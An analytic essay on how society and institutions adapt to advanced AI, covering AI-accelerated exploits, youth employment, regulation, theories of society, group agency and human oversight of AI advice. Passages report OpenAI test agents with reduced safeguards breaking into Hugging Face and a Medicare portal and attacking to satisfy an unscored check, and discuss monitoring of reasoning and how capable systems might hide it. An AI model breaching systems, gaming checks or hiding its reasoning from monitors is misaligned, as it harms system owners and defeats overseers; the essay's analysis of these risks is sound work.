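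Researchers who find a software flaw have traditionally given its maker up to 90 days to fix it before publishing their findings. This assumes that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime, and that attackers will need days or weeks to work out the flaw from its patch. Both assumptions were already failing in the spring. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks. A shorter notice period reduces the chance of a leak but also gives a small website's only administrator less time to act.

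Browser makers could respond within hours because a few companies control most browsers and can update them remotely. PHP runs on millions of machines with different owners, and volunteers did much of the patching, including for older versions. So the fastest response of the month came from the part of the system where control was most concentrated. Altman wants AI to be widely held, which may be wise for other reasons, but a widely held technology can take longer to protect.

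The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that the number of flaws is a poor guide to the number of successful attacks. By mid-November, researchers had publicly disclosed about 100,000 flaws in 2026, and attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or 1.4%, according to CNA's *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026). The true figure must be higher, since some attacks go unnoticed. The Center for AI Safety cites a Reuters report that one criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies. But the internet kept working, and administrators who cannot install every patch at once have reason to start with the small share of flaws that attackers already use.

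In November, a series of system failures cut people off from their bank accounts and made it hard to travel. The causes remain unclear, but experts and US officials told CNA that hurried patching was probably a major factor. Emergency patches now go into critical systems within hours, often without full testing. In the rate model, this society would be closing one gap faster by opening another.

### Young workers

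A shock to jobs is much harder to date than a break-in, because nobody is alerted when a company decides not to hire someone. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records for millions of American workers and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen since late 2022 relative to less exposed ones, even though total employment kept growing. In August 2026 they still found a gap for young workers in exposed jobs. Wu (September 2026), by contrast, looked at unemployment among graduates and found no spike.

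Both can be right, because they measure different things. Suppose a share $e$ of young graduates would normally work in exposed jobs, and employment in those jobs falls by a fraction $d$. Of those who miss out, a share $m$ find other work and a share $x$ stop looking, perhaps to go back to university. If the labour force changes little, the unemployment rate rises by about

$$\Delta U = e\,d\,(1 - m - x)$$

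As an invented but plausible example, suppose a quarter of graduates would have taken jobs exposed to AI, and employment in those jobs falls by 20%. Then 5% of graduates miss out. If 70% of them find other work and 10% return to study, graduate unemployment rises by only one percentage point. That rise is easy to mistake for the effect of a slightly weak economy, even though a fifth of the exposed jobs have gone.

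The gap that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report is also relative, so it can widen because jobs exposed to AI shrink or because other jobs grow, and growth in other jobs would not put anyone out of work. Their age group includes non-graduates, while Wu's graduates include nurses and teachers, whose work AI has changed much less.

Another explanation is remote work. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, so they can be done from home. Beginners are harder to train when their colleagues work elsewhere, and a company that no longer needs its staff in the office may prefer experienced people, or cheaper ones abroad. If remote work explained the whole gap, exposed jobs that require people on site would not show one. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in a 2025 paper that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole pattern. Remote work could still be part of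 the cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom after the pandemic.

The unemployment rate may not be the most informative measure of whether society adapts. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a shop counts as employed, as did a displaced telephone operator who took lower-paid work, so both appear in the statistics as successful adjustments. Employers may also be worse off later. If companies stop training beginners because AI does the beginners' work, they will have fewer experienced people in ten years to check what the AI does.

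### Repairs and promises

The United States responded to AI with measures that differ greatly in force. Illinois passed a law on audits of AI developers, and federal officials opened an investigation into AI companies. A White House agreement with AI companies is voluntary and not legally binding.

An audit law could be the most useful of these, but its value depends on what auditors are allowed to see. If a developer can choose which week auditors examine, as OpenAI did in August, their report may be accurate but omit the most important mistakes. A federal probe could uncover more, but it fixes nothing until it leads to published findings or a penalty. The EU's AI Act already gives regulators some binding powers over developers.

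By the end of November, the record on repairs looked roughly like this:

| | Done | Promised, under way or undecided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI shut down the responsible models, removed the server that agents had misused from its research environment, and required monitoring of reasoning whenever its stronger models train or take tests with tools | Better isolated test computers, training that teaches agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, and automatic shutdown for severe cases |
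| Medicare portal | OpenAI notified the government and apologised; Services Australia worked on securing the portal | An Australian task force, a regulator, mandatory reporting and possibly a new criminal offence |
| October's flaws | Software makers issued patches, and browsers blocked the weak certificates | Installation on all the remaining systems, and a better way to warn users without helping attackers |
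| United States | The Illinois law | The outcome of the federal probe, and whatever companies do under the accord |

Most of the finished work is technical, and companies did it. Nearly everything that would let outsiders discover a problem or compel a repair is unfinished. This is partly because a company can switch off a model in an afternoon, while a parliament cannot pass a good law that fast. But the pauses in training have the same weakness as the accord, because the company that starts a pause decides when it ends.

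### Two readings of the same record

Someone who shares Altman's confidence could point to several of these events. Hugging Face caught an unfamiliar kind of attacker within days and replaced at least some of the stolen credentials before it knew everything that had happened. In October, strangers cooperated to protect websites they did not own, much as Quarantelli would have expected. OpenAI published unflattering details about itself. The harm was limited in every case, and a society can learn from near misses without suffering a disaster. The agents that caused the trouble had reduced safeguards, and OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the hacking exercises when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product.

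That last finding is more reassuring about products than about developers. OpenAI reduces the safeguards in such tests on purpose, to learn what a model can do before deciding how to protect the public from it. The most dangerous version of a model is therefore likely to be running inside the company before any customer or regulator has seen it. Outsiders might notice the effects, as Hugging Face did, but only the developer has the logs needed to explain them.

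As with the history of earlier upheavals, there is also a selection problem, because the public knows only about incidents that somebody found and disclosed. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of runs for behaviour it had recently learned to look for. Nobody knows how many incidents a different search would find, or how many other companies have searched as hard. A low number of known incidents would be good news if detection were reliable, but the Medicare case suggests it is not.

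The agents were also fairly easy to catch. They wrote down what they were doing in language that people could read. They got in each other's way, and some refused to take part. Many kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's scoring system did not make. An AI system that exceeded the best humans at nearly all cognitive work would presumably make fewer such mistakes, and if it had reason to hide, its notes might reveal much less. Catching these careless agents is therefore weak evidence that institutions could catch more careful ones, though better monitoring could compensate for some of the added difficulty, and OpenAI's investigation did improve its monitors.

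I expect the pessimists to be wrong about the next few incidents of this size, but I think the optimists are overconfident about larger ones.

How quickly outsiders learn of a breach matters a great deal. If AI capability doubles every four months, as the faster estimates suggest, it grows by about 60% in the 83 days Australia waited for its email. The people involved could still end each incident by ordinary means, such as stopping a test, cancelling a password or taking a website offline. Those means work only while people run the systems and can do without them for a while.

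## What "society" can mean when AI systems hold the most capable roles

In the incidents of 2026, people found the breaches, cancelled the passwords and argued about who was to blame. "Society" could mean those people or the institutions they worked for, and the difference hardly mattered because neither could have responded without the other. Once AI systems do most of the work, institutions may no longer need people in order to respond. Mowshowitz's question about what society is when the most capable agents are AIs then has at least four answers, and an event that ends a society in one sense may leave it unharmed in another.

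The word "humanity" is similarly ambiguous. KunYuan, the founder of a small AI lab in Singapore, writes in an opinion essay that people who want to protect humanity may mean the species, its preferences, the members of an institutional order, or an open set of future possibilities. Someone who worries about humans losing power may therefore end up defending only the continuity of institutions.

### Four meanings of society

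In the simplest sense, a society is a population of persons, such as everyone who lives in a country or on Earth. It lasts until its members die out or leave. Members do not have to be useful, free or in charge of anything, so babies and people who have never worked belong to it too.

In *Social Systems*, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1995) thought that society consists of communications, and that people, with their bodies and thoughts, are outside it, in its environment. A communication combines a piece of information, the way someone utters it, and someone else's understanding of it. Tække (2025), in *Cognition as Communication*, gives the example of an exam grade. The examiner gives an A rather than any other grade and does so in a firm tone, and the student accepts it without protest. All of this belongs to society, but the student's relief does not, unless she tells someone.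 Tække also reports Luhmann's view that describing society through individuals is like explaining a house only by its bricks.

In a lecture, *System as Difference* (2006), Luhmann explained why he preferred communications to actions. People can act alone, for example by brushing their teeth, but communication requires someone else who understands it, or who misunderstands it well enough to carry on. Each communication can lead to another, and the system exists as long as the chain continues. Unlike an animal, whose death is a definite event, a society can replace one structure after another and remain the same system, so by Luhmann's definition it ends only if communication stops.

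In this sense, the claim that society is resilient is nearly impossible to refute. A country could go through famine, conquest and dictatorship, and its society would still have survived because people kept trading and giving orders. Luhmann would not have called that a success. Tække stresses that Luhmann's theory describes how societies work and does not say what a good one would be.

In Niklas Luhmann's account, modern society requires more than continued communication. According to the foreword to *Social Systems*, it reproduces itself through separate function systems such as the economy, law, politics and science, none of which can control or replace another. If one AI developer could settle court cases, scientific disputes and elections to suit its profits, communication would continue, but society would no longer be modern in this sense.

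Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, defined a society as a more or less self-sufficient association of persons who accept certain rules as binding and mostly follow them. The rules are for cooperation that advances the good of those taking part, so he called society "a cooperative venture for mutual advantage". Its members have a common interest in cooperating, because it gives all of them a better life than any could have alone, but their interests also conflict, because each wants a larger share of what they produce together. Rawls thinks of the members as beings with ends of their own and a sense of justice. He does not say in these passages when a society ends, but by his definition it would end if most members stopped following the rules. People who had to obey the rules but gained nothing from them would also no longer be members.

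A society can also be a people that governs itself. Its members are citizens, so a foreign resident may belong to the population but not to the people. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that if a people promises simply to obey, it dissolves itself by doing so and stops being a people. Rulers may still give orders on its behalf, as long as the people are free to oppose them and choose not to. A people in this sense can survive poverty, but it ceases to exist under a master it cannot remove, even if its members live comfortably.

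### Four cases

Suppose that AI companies run the whole economy and their human owners do nothing except receive income. Or suppose that a country staffs its ministries with AI systems, and elected humans remain at the top. The other two cases are a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, about a prosperous world with nobody in it to benefit, and the fate of working horses in the United States after engines replaced them. The four meanings give these results:

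| | Population of persons | System of communications | Cooperative venture | Self-governing people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies with human owners | Survives if income reaches everyone | Survives | Survives among humans, but in a weaker form | Survives if people can still change the rules |
| Bostrom's world without beneficiaries | Ends | Survives only if understanding does not require consciousness | Ends | Ends |
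| Horses after engines | Not persons, but their numbers fell by almost 90% | Horses never took part | Horses were never members | Horses were never members |
| AI ministries under elected humans | Survives | Survives | Survives if citizens can tell that institutions are fair | Survives if ministers and voters can overrule the AI |

American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Over the same period, registered motor vehicles in the country rose from about 2.5 million to about 74 million. American transport adapted very well to the engine, but most of the animals that had provided it disappeared, as farmers bred fewer and sold many for slaughter. Horse numbers later recovered to several million, mainly because people enjoy riding and keeping them.

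The example of horses shows that a function can thrive while those who used to perform it dwindle, but it doesn't show that this will happen to people. Horses never agreed to rules or took part in government, while humans start out as members of society in both Rawls's and Rousseau's senses. But someone who says that "transport" adapted and someone who asks how the horses fared are talking about different things, and the same confusion is possible with "society".

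The owners in the first case might live very well. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* suggests that aristocrats, bohemians, monks, athletes and retired people give some idea of how humans could spend their time. The population would survive, although people without shares would need some other income. Society in Luhmann's sense would change little, because companies would still make contracts and owners would still spend their dividends.

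Rawls's definition is harder to apply. If the AI systems have no good of their own, they are more like oil wells than partners, and only humans are cooperating. They still cooperate in a real sense, because owners can enjoy their property only if other people respect it. Rawls argued that better-off people can expect others to cooperate willingly only on fair terms, since everyone's well-being depends on the scheme. That reason weakens if AI systems guard the property as well as do the work. Rawls's theory also depends on simplifications. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* notes that they set aside questions about disability, which he called one of the "problems of extension" and took up only late in his career. In an economy that needs no human work, nearly everyone would be in the position of the disabled people whose case he postponed.

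Mowshowitz thinks that the foundations of social contract theory do not hold in a world with superintelligence. He is probably right about contracts that people keep because each can help or hurt the others. But Rawls's contract is hypothetical. He asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own class, intelligence or strength. Someone who might turn out to be unable to contribute has good reason to reject principles that abandon such people. We can therefore still use Rawls's approach to work out what the owners of AI owe everybody else, although it provides no way to enforce those obligations.

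In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a society with structures far more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but without any being that is conscious or whose welfare matters morally. He compares it to "a Disneyland with no children". It would have no population of persons and nobody for a cooperative venture to benefit. Machines might still hold elections, but these would not be a way for a people to govern itself.

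Luhmann's theory does not include human beings in society, but that does not by itself show that society could do without them. Luhmann also said that somebody must be there who can hear or read. Baecker, in *Who Qualifies for Communication?*, concludes from this that a social system falters if it has no consciousness to address. Luhmann's theory therefore allows for a society without people only if something that is not conscious can understand a message in the sense he requires.

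Of the four cases, the AI ministries are the closest to present practice. Citizens still live and trade, and politics still produces binding decisions. But in what Rawls called a well-ordered society, the main institutions must also generally satisfy shared principles of justice, and people must generally know that they do. If an AI system decides benefit claims by methods nobody can follow, every decision may be fair, but citizens would have to take that on trust.

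Self-government depends on what the elected humans do. KunYuan describes a "human-at-the-end", who approves a decision after AI has defined the problem, screened the evidence, ranked the options and written the reasons. The decision is recorded as hers, but she contributed very little. Ministers already rely on civil servants for much of this work. But civil servants disagree with each other, resign in protest and vote, and a minister who distrusts one official's advice can ask another. AI systems from rival developers might disagree too. To pass Rousseau's test, ministers and voters must be free to oppose what the systems propose, which requires both a legal right to refuse and someone able to prepare an alternative.

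### The charge of equivocation

Some people argue that society came through earlier upheavals and will therefore probably come through superintelligence. Critics can object that this argument equivocates, meaning that the word "society" changes its meaning between the premise and the conclusion.

In the premise that society has absorbed past shocks, "society" can mean the people, the institutions or both, because people filled every role in the institutions. Japan's cities, for example, could not have recovered without Japanese people in them. In the conclusion that society can absorb superintelligence, the choice of meaning matters, because AI systems could hold the most capable roles. If society means a system of communications or functions, history supports the conclusion fairly well, but the system might continue largely without us. The conclusion is reassuring only if society means the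 people, and history supports that version much less.

The gap is easier to see in the notation of probability. Let $W$ mean that institutions keep working, $F$ that people fare well, and $R$ that people fill most of the important roles. History tells us something about

$$\Pr(F \mid W, R)$$

but an optimist about superintelligence needs to know

$$\Pr(F \mid W, \text{not } R)$$

The two probabilities could be close, but the historical record cannot show that they are, because $R$ was true in every past case. Even the first probability depends on which people are considered. After telephone exchanges switched to dial, employment among young women held up, but many of the displaced operators did worse.

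Altman is probably not equivocating about "society". He writes about the collective will and wisdom of people, so he seems to mean people throughout. If so, his argument is consistent, but its evidence comes from conditions that his own plan would abolish. The ambiguity of the word could cause more harm later, when officials have to judge whether society did adapt. They will have good data on output, but output could look excellent in all four cases.

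Defenders of the argument can repair it by saying what they mean by "society." They could predict, for example, that the human population will live at least as well as it does now and that peoples will still decide their own rules. This claim is much better because we can imagine it being false, but it needs new evidence.

On living standards, the defender needs cases in which people did well although others had no economic use for them. Rich countries provide some, because they care for many severely disabled people who will never do paid work, and most citizens would be ashamed to stop. This counts against the view that people are safe only while they are useful. But the carers and taxpayers are the relatives and fellow citizens of those they support, and any of them could become disabled too. The defender would have to show either that institutions run by AI would do the same, or that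 humans would keep enough power to make them do it.

Researchers could look for early signs by comparing public agencies or industries in which AI does different shares of the work. If people's incomes, health and success in appeals are as good where AI does two-thirds of the work as where it does a tenth, the defender's case becomes stronger, but not conclusive, because people might lose their influence only when the last roles that others depend on disappear.

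Showing that people still govern themselves requires a different kind of evidence. Ministers who approve nearly everything an AI system recommends may be in charge of an excellent adviser or unable to refuse it, and their approvals look the same in both cases. Better evidence would be cases where ministers or voters rejected the system's advice on something important, chose another policy and saw it carried out. Little such evidence can exist yet, because hardly any government depends mainly on AI.

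### Whether AI systems could be members

The defender could instead count AI systems as part of society. A world run by AI systems would then still have a society, even if humans played only a small part in it.

One argument for membership is based on what a participant can do. Baecker points out that the idea that only humans can communicate is modern. Earlier societies also treated gods, spirits, animals and plants as partners in communication. Hippe (2024), in *Transklassische maschinelle Systeme*, notes that Luhmann deliberately left open how computers might connect with communication. Baecker, who wrote before chatbots became common, asks what qualifies human beings to communicate and whether something else could have the same qualities. A participant must be independent, with its own memories and expectations and the ability to turn away. It must also be able to refer to itself and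 to others, and be too complex for others to see through. One useful sign of communication is that participants correct errors when others point them out.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are a case for this test. Agents acted on each other's messages, and some refused to take part. If that was communication, it was a small social system with no humans in it. Their independence was limited, since OpenAI could shut them down and they existed only to do its tests. According to Baecker, Luhmann doubted that computers would qualify, because communication requires dealing with ignorance as well as knowledge. Agents that post questions to each other at least appear to do some of this.

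If performing a function is enough to make something a member of society, "society adapted" means only that some participants still understand one another. A market in which AI systems trade in terms no human can follow would meet that standard. Function is also a poor guide to whom we should care about, since it might include a trading program and would exclude a newborn baby.

Moral status would be a better ground. If an AI system can suffer, or if its life can go well or badly for it, then its welfare matters whether or not it is useful. It might also be a person. In the 17th century, John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places, and this definition does not obviously exclude machines. A population of persons could then include AI systems, and Bostrom's empty world would become inhabited if its machines became conscious.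 "Society adapted" could be true of a future in which billions of AI systems flourish and humans slowly die out. But there is no generally accepted test for consciousness in AI, so two observers of the same prosperous world could disagree about whether anyone lives in it.

Legal personhood is easier to establish because a parliament can grant it. Companies can own property and sue, though nobody thinks they feel pain. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with human guardians to act for it, but neither the river nor a company can vote. The law has also denied full personhood to enslaved people, so legal status is an unreliable guide to who matters morally. If AI systems could own shares, they might gradually replace the human owners in the first case, and the change might barely show in the national accounts. A report that "legal persons" had adapted well could then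 leave out most human beings.

Some utilitarians argue that favouring humans is arbitrary, because what matters is whether a being can feel, not what its mind runs on. On this view, a peaceful decline in human power could be good. The industrial revolution cost the aristocracy much of its power, but aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, and almost everyone else gained. We also think it is good that children grow up and pursue their own aims. Each of us is already far weaker than the rest of humanity combined, yet most of us rely on the law for safety.

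These comparisons are weaker than they look. The people who displaced the aristocrats could benefit from their new position, but we do not know whether AI systems could benefit from theirs. The law protects weak individuals partly because each member of the strong majority needs the same protection. Superintelligent systems might not need us to protect them, and it is unclear why our laws would bind systems far more capable than we are unless their developers had made them want to obey.

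Property might not protect human influence either. Suppose humans own 99% of all capital and earn 5% a year on it, while AI owners earn 10%, and everyone reinvests everything. If the starting ratio is 99 to 1, the two sides are equal after $t$ years, where

$$99 \times 1.05^t = 1.10^t$$

This gives about 99 years. Humans could avoid the decline by hiring AI managers who earn the higher return for them, if those managers are loyal and cheap. Even without them, human wealth would by then be more than 100 times its starting level. That outcome could satisfy someone who cares only about welfare, but it would concern someone who cares about self-government, because humans would be about to become minority owners of the economy.

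A defender of human priority can also accept that AI systems matter morally without making them citizens. Countries recognise that foreigners can suffer but do not let them vote. But many people think it unjust to govern long-term residents without ever offering them a vote, and AI systems with interests of their own would live under our laws permanently.

Copying is a more practical obstacle to admitting AI systems as equal members of society. The owner of a data centre might be able to make a million copies of an AI system before an election, which nobody can do with an adult human. If each copy had one vote, the owner could buy voters by paying for computing. The same problem affects any measure of welfare that counts every mind equally, since a developer could raise a society's score by running more contented copies. AI systems may still have moral claims, but people would need different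 rules for voting and for counting welfare before admitting them as equals. Human voters could choose to admit them, but if the new members became the majority, humans might no longer have the votes to reverse the decision.

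## When humans still act as a group

Altman's plan needs a people that governs itself, but philosophers disagree about what it takes for many people to act together. They have mostly studied small cases, such as couples out for a walk and committees that vote. These cases help show what a country could lose if it still holds elections but AI systems do most of its thinking.

A group agent is an organised group, such as a company or a state, that forms judgements and aims and acts on them as one. Collective human agency is people's joint ability to form aims, understand their situation and change what happens accordingly. So far the two have nearly always occurred together, because every company and state has consisted of people.

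### How a group can have a mind of its own

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List counts something as an agent if it represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on its surroundings accordingly. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it is an agent. So is a company that holds a view of its market, aims at profit, and buys and sells. List thinks firms and states really are agents, because economists and political scientists can't explain what they do without treating them as agents. The pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, and neither are villagers who merely cooperate.

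A sceptic can reply that a group's judgement is only shorthand for what its members think. Philip Pettit, who developed the theory with List, answers with a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. In the version in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, three colleagues at a Chicago airport agree to take the train only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough:

| | Safe? | Quick? | Scenic? | Take the train? |
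| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each colleague opposes taking the train for a different reason, but a majority rejects each reason. If they vote directly on whether to take the train, the group refuses it, even though majorities judge it to be safe, quick and scenic. If they vote on the reasons instead and follow the results, all three board a train that none of them wanted to take. Pettit argues that a group that reasons from such votes can hold a view that no member holds, and so has a mind of its own.

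One objection is that the members may want their group to be consistent, in which case their individual aims fully explain what the group does. Members can also lie about their views. If A falsely claims to think the train is unsafe, the majority view on safety changes and the group stays off the train, as A wanted.

Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* has a version with more at stake. Three judges must order a retrial if the trial used inadmissible evidence or the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the complaint about evidence, another accepts only the complaint about the confession, and the third accepts neither. If they vote directly on the retrial, they grant it by two to one, but if they vote on each complaint separately, they reject both by two to one and the defendant gets no retrial. The judges' honest opinions are the same in both cases, so an AI system that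 prepared the court's agenda could decide the outcome by choosing which question they vote on, without voting, lying or changing anybody's mind.

### Shared intentions and joint commitments

A group agent can also pursue an aim that its members don't care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an American graduate student who does rocket research during the space race. The United States wants to beat the Soviet Union, but the student only wants to have a career and pay his mortgage. He is part of the group agent without sharing its purpose, so some philosophers look for a closer bond between people who act together.

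On Michael Bratman's account, people act together when their intentions fit together. Two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, each intends to do so through plans compatible with the other's, and both know all this. If one plans to paint the whole house green and the other plans to paint it purple, they don't yet share an intention. People who share an intention can have different motives, as rival parties do when they pass a law together. But *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) limits the account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. It covers a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor, so it may fit a board of equals better than a country.

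David Velleman pointed out a problem with any such account. People can intend only what they think is up to them to settle, and neither of two people can settle alone what they do together. Bratman replies that I can still intend our joint action if I can reasonably predict that you will do your part. This reply works less well when an AI system settles the matter. If a ministry's systems will produce the same budget whatever the ministers think, the ministers can predict the budget and hope for it, but they can hardly intend it.

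Margaret Gilbert (2015) argues in *Joint Commitment* that joint commitments hold a group together. People create one when each openly expresses readiness to be committed and all of them know this. For example, Bob asks Lily to dance and she says yes. Normally, neither can then cancel the commitment alone, and each has the standing to demand that the other keep it.

Gilbert's theory also allows for delegation. If Jane tells her husband to decide where they go and he agrees, his later choice commits them both. A people could perhaps authorise an AI system in a similar way, and there would then be some reason to call its decisions theirs. But Bratman, in *Two faces of our idea of acting together*, objects that obligations alone don't explain joint action the way intentions do. This matters for delegation to AI because a people could remain bound by a constitution they all accept, and keep every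 right to complain when officials break it, while nothing they now think affects what the government does.

### A company with no human judgement left

Suppose an insurance company replaces its clerks, then its managers and finally its directors with AI systems. It keeps its name, contracts and licence. It still has a view of which claims are genuine, aims to make a profit and pays out money. By List's three conditions it remains an agent, because none of them requires human members. List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

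Its relation to people does change. An ordinary group agent's views depend on its members' views, though sometimes in a complicated way, as the train example shows. But List observes that the people who design an AI system only influence it from outside, much as parents influence a child who grows up to be a separate agent. Once the insurer's last director has gone, no human can change the company's position just by changing their own mind. We could call what remains a group agent made up of AI systems, or just an AI system with a company's legal status. Either way, a country may have lost its collective human agency even though its companies and ministries all keep working.

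Some people would still carry responsibility for the insurer. List counts those who knowingly operate a system, authorise it as owners or regulators, or design it. But he also thinks an agent can fittingly be held responsible only if it can make moral judgements, has the information it needs to assess its choices and has control over them. The insurer's human shareholders might have authorised everything without having that information or control. Something similar has happened in a company run by people. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm.

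### Three tests for collective human agency

These theories explain what acting together is, but an outsider who wants to know whether a public still governs itself needs something easier to apply. Three tests seem reasonable:

- **Difference:** outcomes would differ if people judged differently.
- **Reasons:** people can understand and contest the reasons for decisions.
- **Exit:** people can withdraw the delegation.

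The difference test rules out cases in which AI systems make the decisions and people merely happen to agree with them. Passing the test doesn't require actual conflict. A government may agree with a good adviser for years, and the test depends only on what would happen if the government came to disagree. Philosophers might object by imagining a hidden overseer who would step in if people chose badly, but never has to. Everything that happens then results from people's own judgement, so it seems odd to say that they lack agency. But they have it only as long as the overseer approves of how they use it, so they have lost something important. Courts also overrule majorities, but people wrote the constitutions that courts apply and can amend them.

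The reasons test is needed because even people who pulled levers at random would make a difference. It is enough if some people understand a decision, if others can question and replace those people, and if a good objection can change the result. Requiring every citizen to understand every decision would be absurd, and no democracy has ever worked like that. A harder problem is that an AI system can produce fluent reasons that had nothing to do with its decision, so people need a way to check them. If a system's stated reason for refusing a loan is the applicant's debts, an auditor can submit the same application without the debts and see whether the answer changes.

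Without the exit test, a public could pass the other two tests merely because whoever runs the system allows it. People also change their minds about what they want, so they may later want to withdraw a delegation that once suited them. They then need both the legal power to do so and a replacement that can do the work without burdening them more than they can bear. People often make delegation hard to withdraw on purpose, as when a parliament gives a central bank independence. This is compatible with the test because the parliament can take the independence back, even if this takes years. But a right to switch off a system fails the test if using it would close every hospital.

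In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a related standard for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. The first condition, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a soldier who presses a button without understanding the system does not meaningfully control it.

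Tracing is close to the reasons test, but their standard applies to the people around a particular system, while the three tests apply to a group. A dictator could have meaningful control over AI systems that he understood and that followed his reasons, while nobody else in the country had any influence. Tracking could also hold without exit, if a system followed our reasons perfectly but nobody could switch it off. We may want one responsible commander for a missile, but a country that governs itself needs more. Their standard does have an advantage when decisions are too fast for anyone to judge, such as those of a self-driving car. People can then only make sure in advance that the system follows their reasons.

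### Two boards with the same agreement rate

Suppose two hospital boards each receive 100 spending recommendations from an AI system. Eight of the 100 are faulty, and each board accepts 98.

The checking board picks 25 recommendations at random. Its staff work out their own answers before looking at the system's. They find faults in two, and the board overturns those and records why. The guessing board can't judge any of the recommendations. Its members worry that approving everything would make them look idle, so they send back two, more or less at random. There is about an 85% chance that both were good.

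The agreement rate cannot tell the boards apart, because it counts how often they say no and ignores whether they had a reason to. If a board checks $k$ of 100 recommendations, a share $q$ of them is faulty and the board recognises a fault with probability $c$, then on average it accepts

$$100 - kqc$$

With $k = 25$, $q = 0.08$ and $c = 1$, that is 98. The guessing board accepts 98 whatever $q$ is, so the boards come apart only when the quality of the advice changes:

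| Faulty recommendations | Checking board accepts | Guessing board accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 98 |
| 8% | 98 | 98 |
| 40% | 90 | 98 |

When the advice is perfect, the checking board looks more like a rubber stamp than the guessing board, even though it is the better board. Outsiders usually don't know how many recommendations are faulty, but they can test a board by planting bad ones. If an inspector hid 20 bad recommendations among the next 100, the checking board would catch about five, while the guessing board would catch fewer than one on average.

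The checking board found two faults in a sample of 25 recommendations. This suggests about six more among the 75 it approved without checking, although the sample is small. The board should check more of them or decide that the remaining errors are acceptable.

The guessing board passes a crude version of the difference test, since its two refusals changed what the hospital bought. But it would have made the same decisions whether the advice was excellent or terrible, so the outcomes did not depend on any judgement about the advice. The board may also have the legal right to cancel the contract for the AI system, but without anyone who can tell good advice from bad, it cannot know when to do so.

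### Deference and lost skill

A board with enough staff to check AI advice can still end up like the guessing board if the staff tend to accept whatever the system recommends. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, review several experiments on this. Gaube and colleagues asked physicians to interpret chest X-rays and gave them diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Wrong advice made the physicians less accurate, whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

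Designers can make people less likely to defer to AI. In an experiment with 199 participants, also reviewed by Liu and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations of AI advice with designs that forced people to think harder about the advice. The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but participants liked them less. A company that chooses software based on what its staff prefer may therefore buy the kind that makes them worse at catching errors.

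Loss of skill is slower and harder to measure. In a 2025 paper, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found growths in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before the centres introduced it. The study was observational, so changes in workload or in the mix of patients may explain part of the drop. Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did much better during practice than students without one, but scored 17% worse in a later exam that both groups took without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

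AI can also help people learn. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents who got an AI assistant at different times. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The assistant may have taught them faster, or it may partly have done the work for them. Liu and colleagues suggest giving less experienced workers occasional tasks without AI to find out which it is. These tasks would also give institutions an easy way to monitor the reasons and exit tests, because a staff that slowly loses its skills can fail both without anyone having decided to give up control.

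### Reliance on experts

People already depend on experts they can't check. Few patients can tell whether a surgeon chose the right operation, and few voters can check a central bank's forecasts. The X-ray experiment suggests that doctors follow bad human advice as readily as bad AI advice. If this dependence is compatible with self-government, why should dependence on AI systems be different?

Human experts check each other. A patient can get a second opinion, and scientists make their names by showing that other scientists are wrong. AI systems from different companies can also check each other, but they learn from much of the same data, so they may make the same mistakes. One advantage of AI systems is that an inspector can test them on thousands of past cases, which no surgeon would have time for. But the inspector needs to know the right answers, and nobody knows them for a new policy.

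Human experts also tend to share some interests with the people they serve. Pilots want the plane to land safely, and judges live under the laws they interpret. These shared interests don't always protect people, since an adviser paid on commission can profit from selling a client a bad investment. An AI system may have no stake in the outcome, or it may have aims that its developer did not intend. Even a system that works as intended may serve its developer's interests better than its user's.

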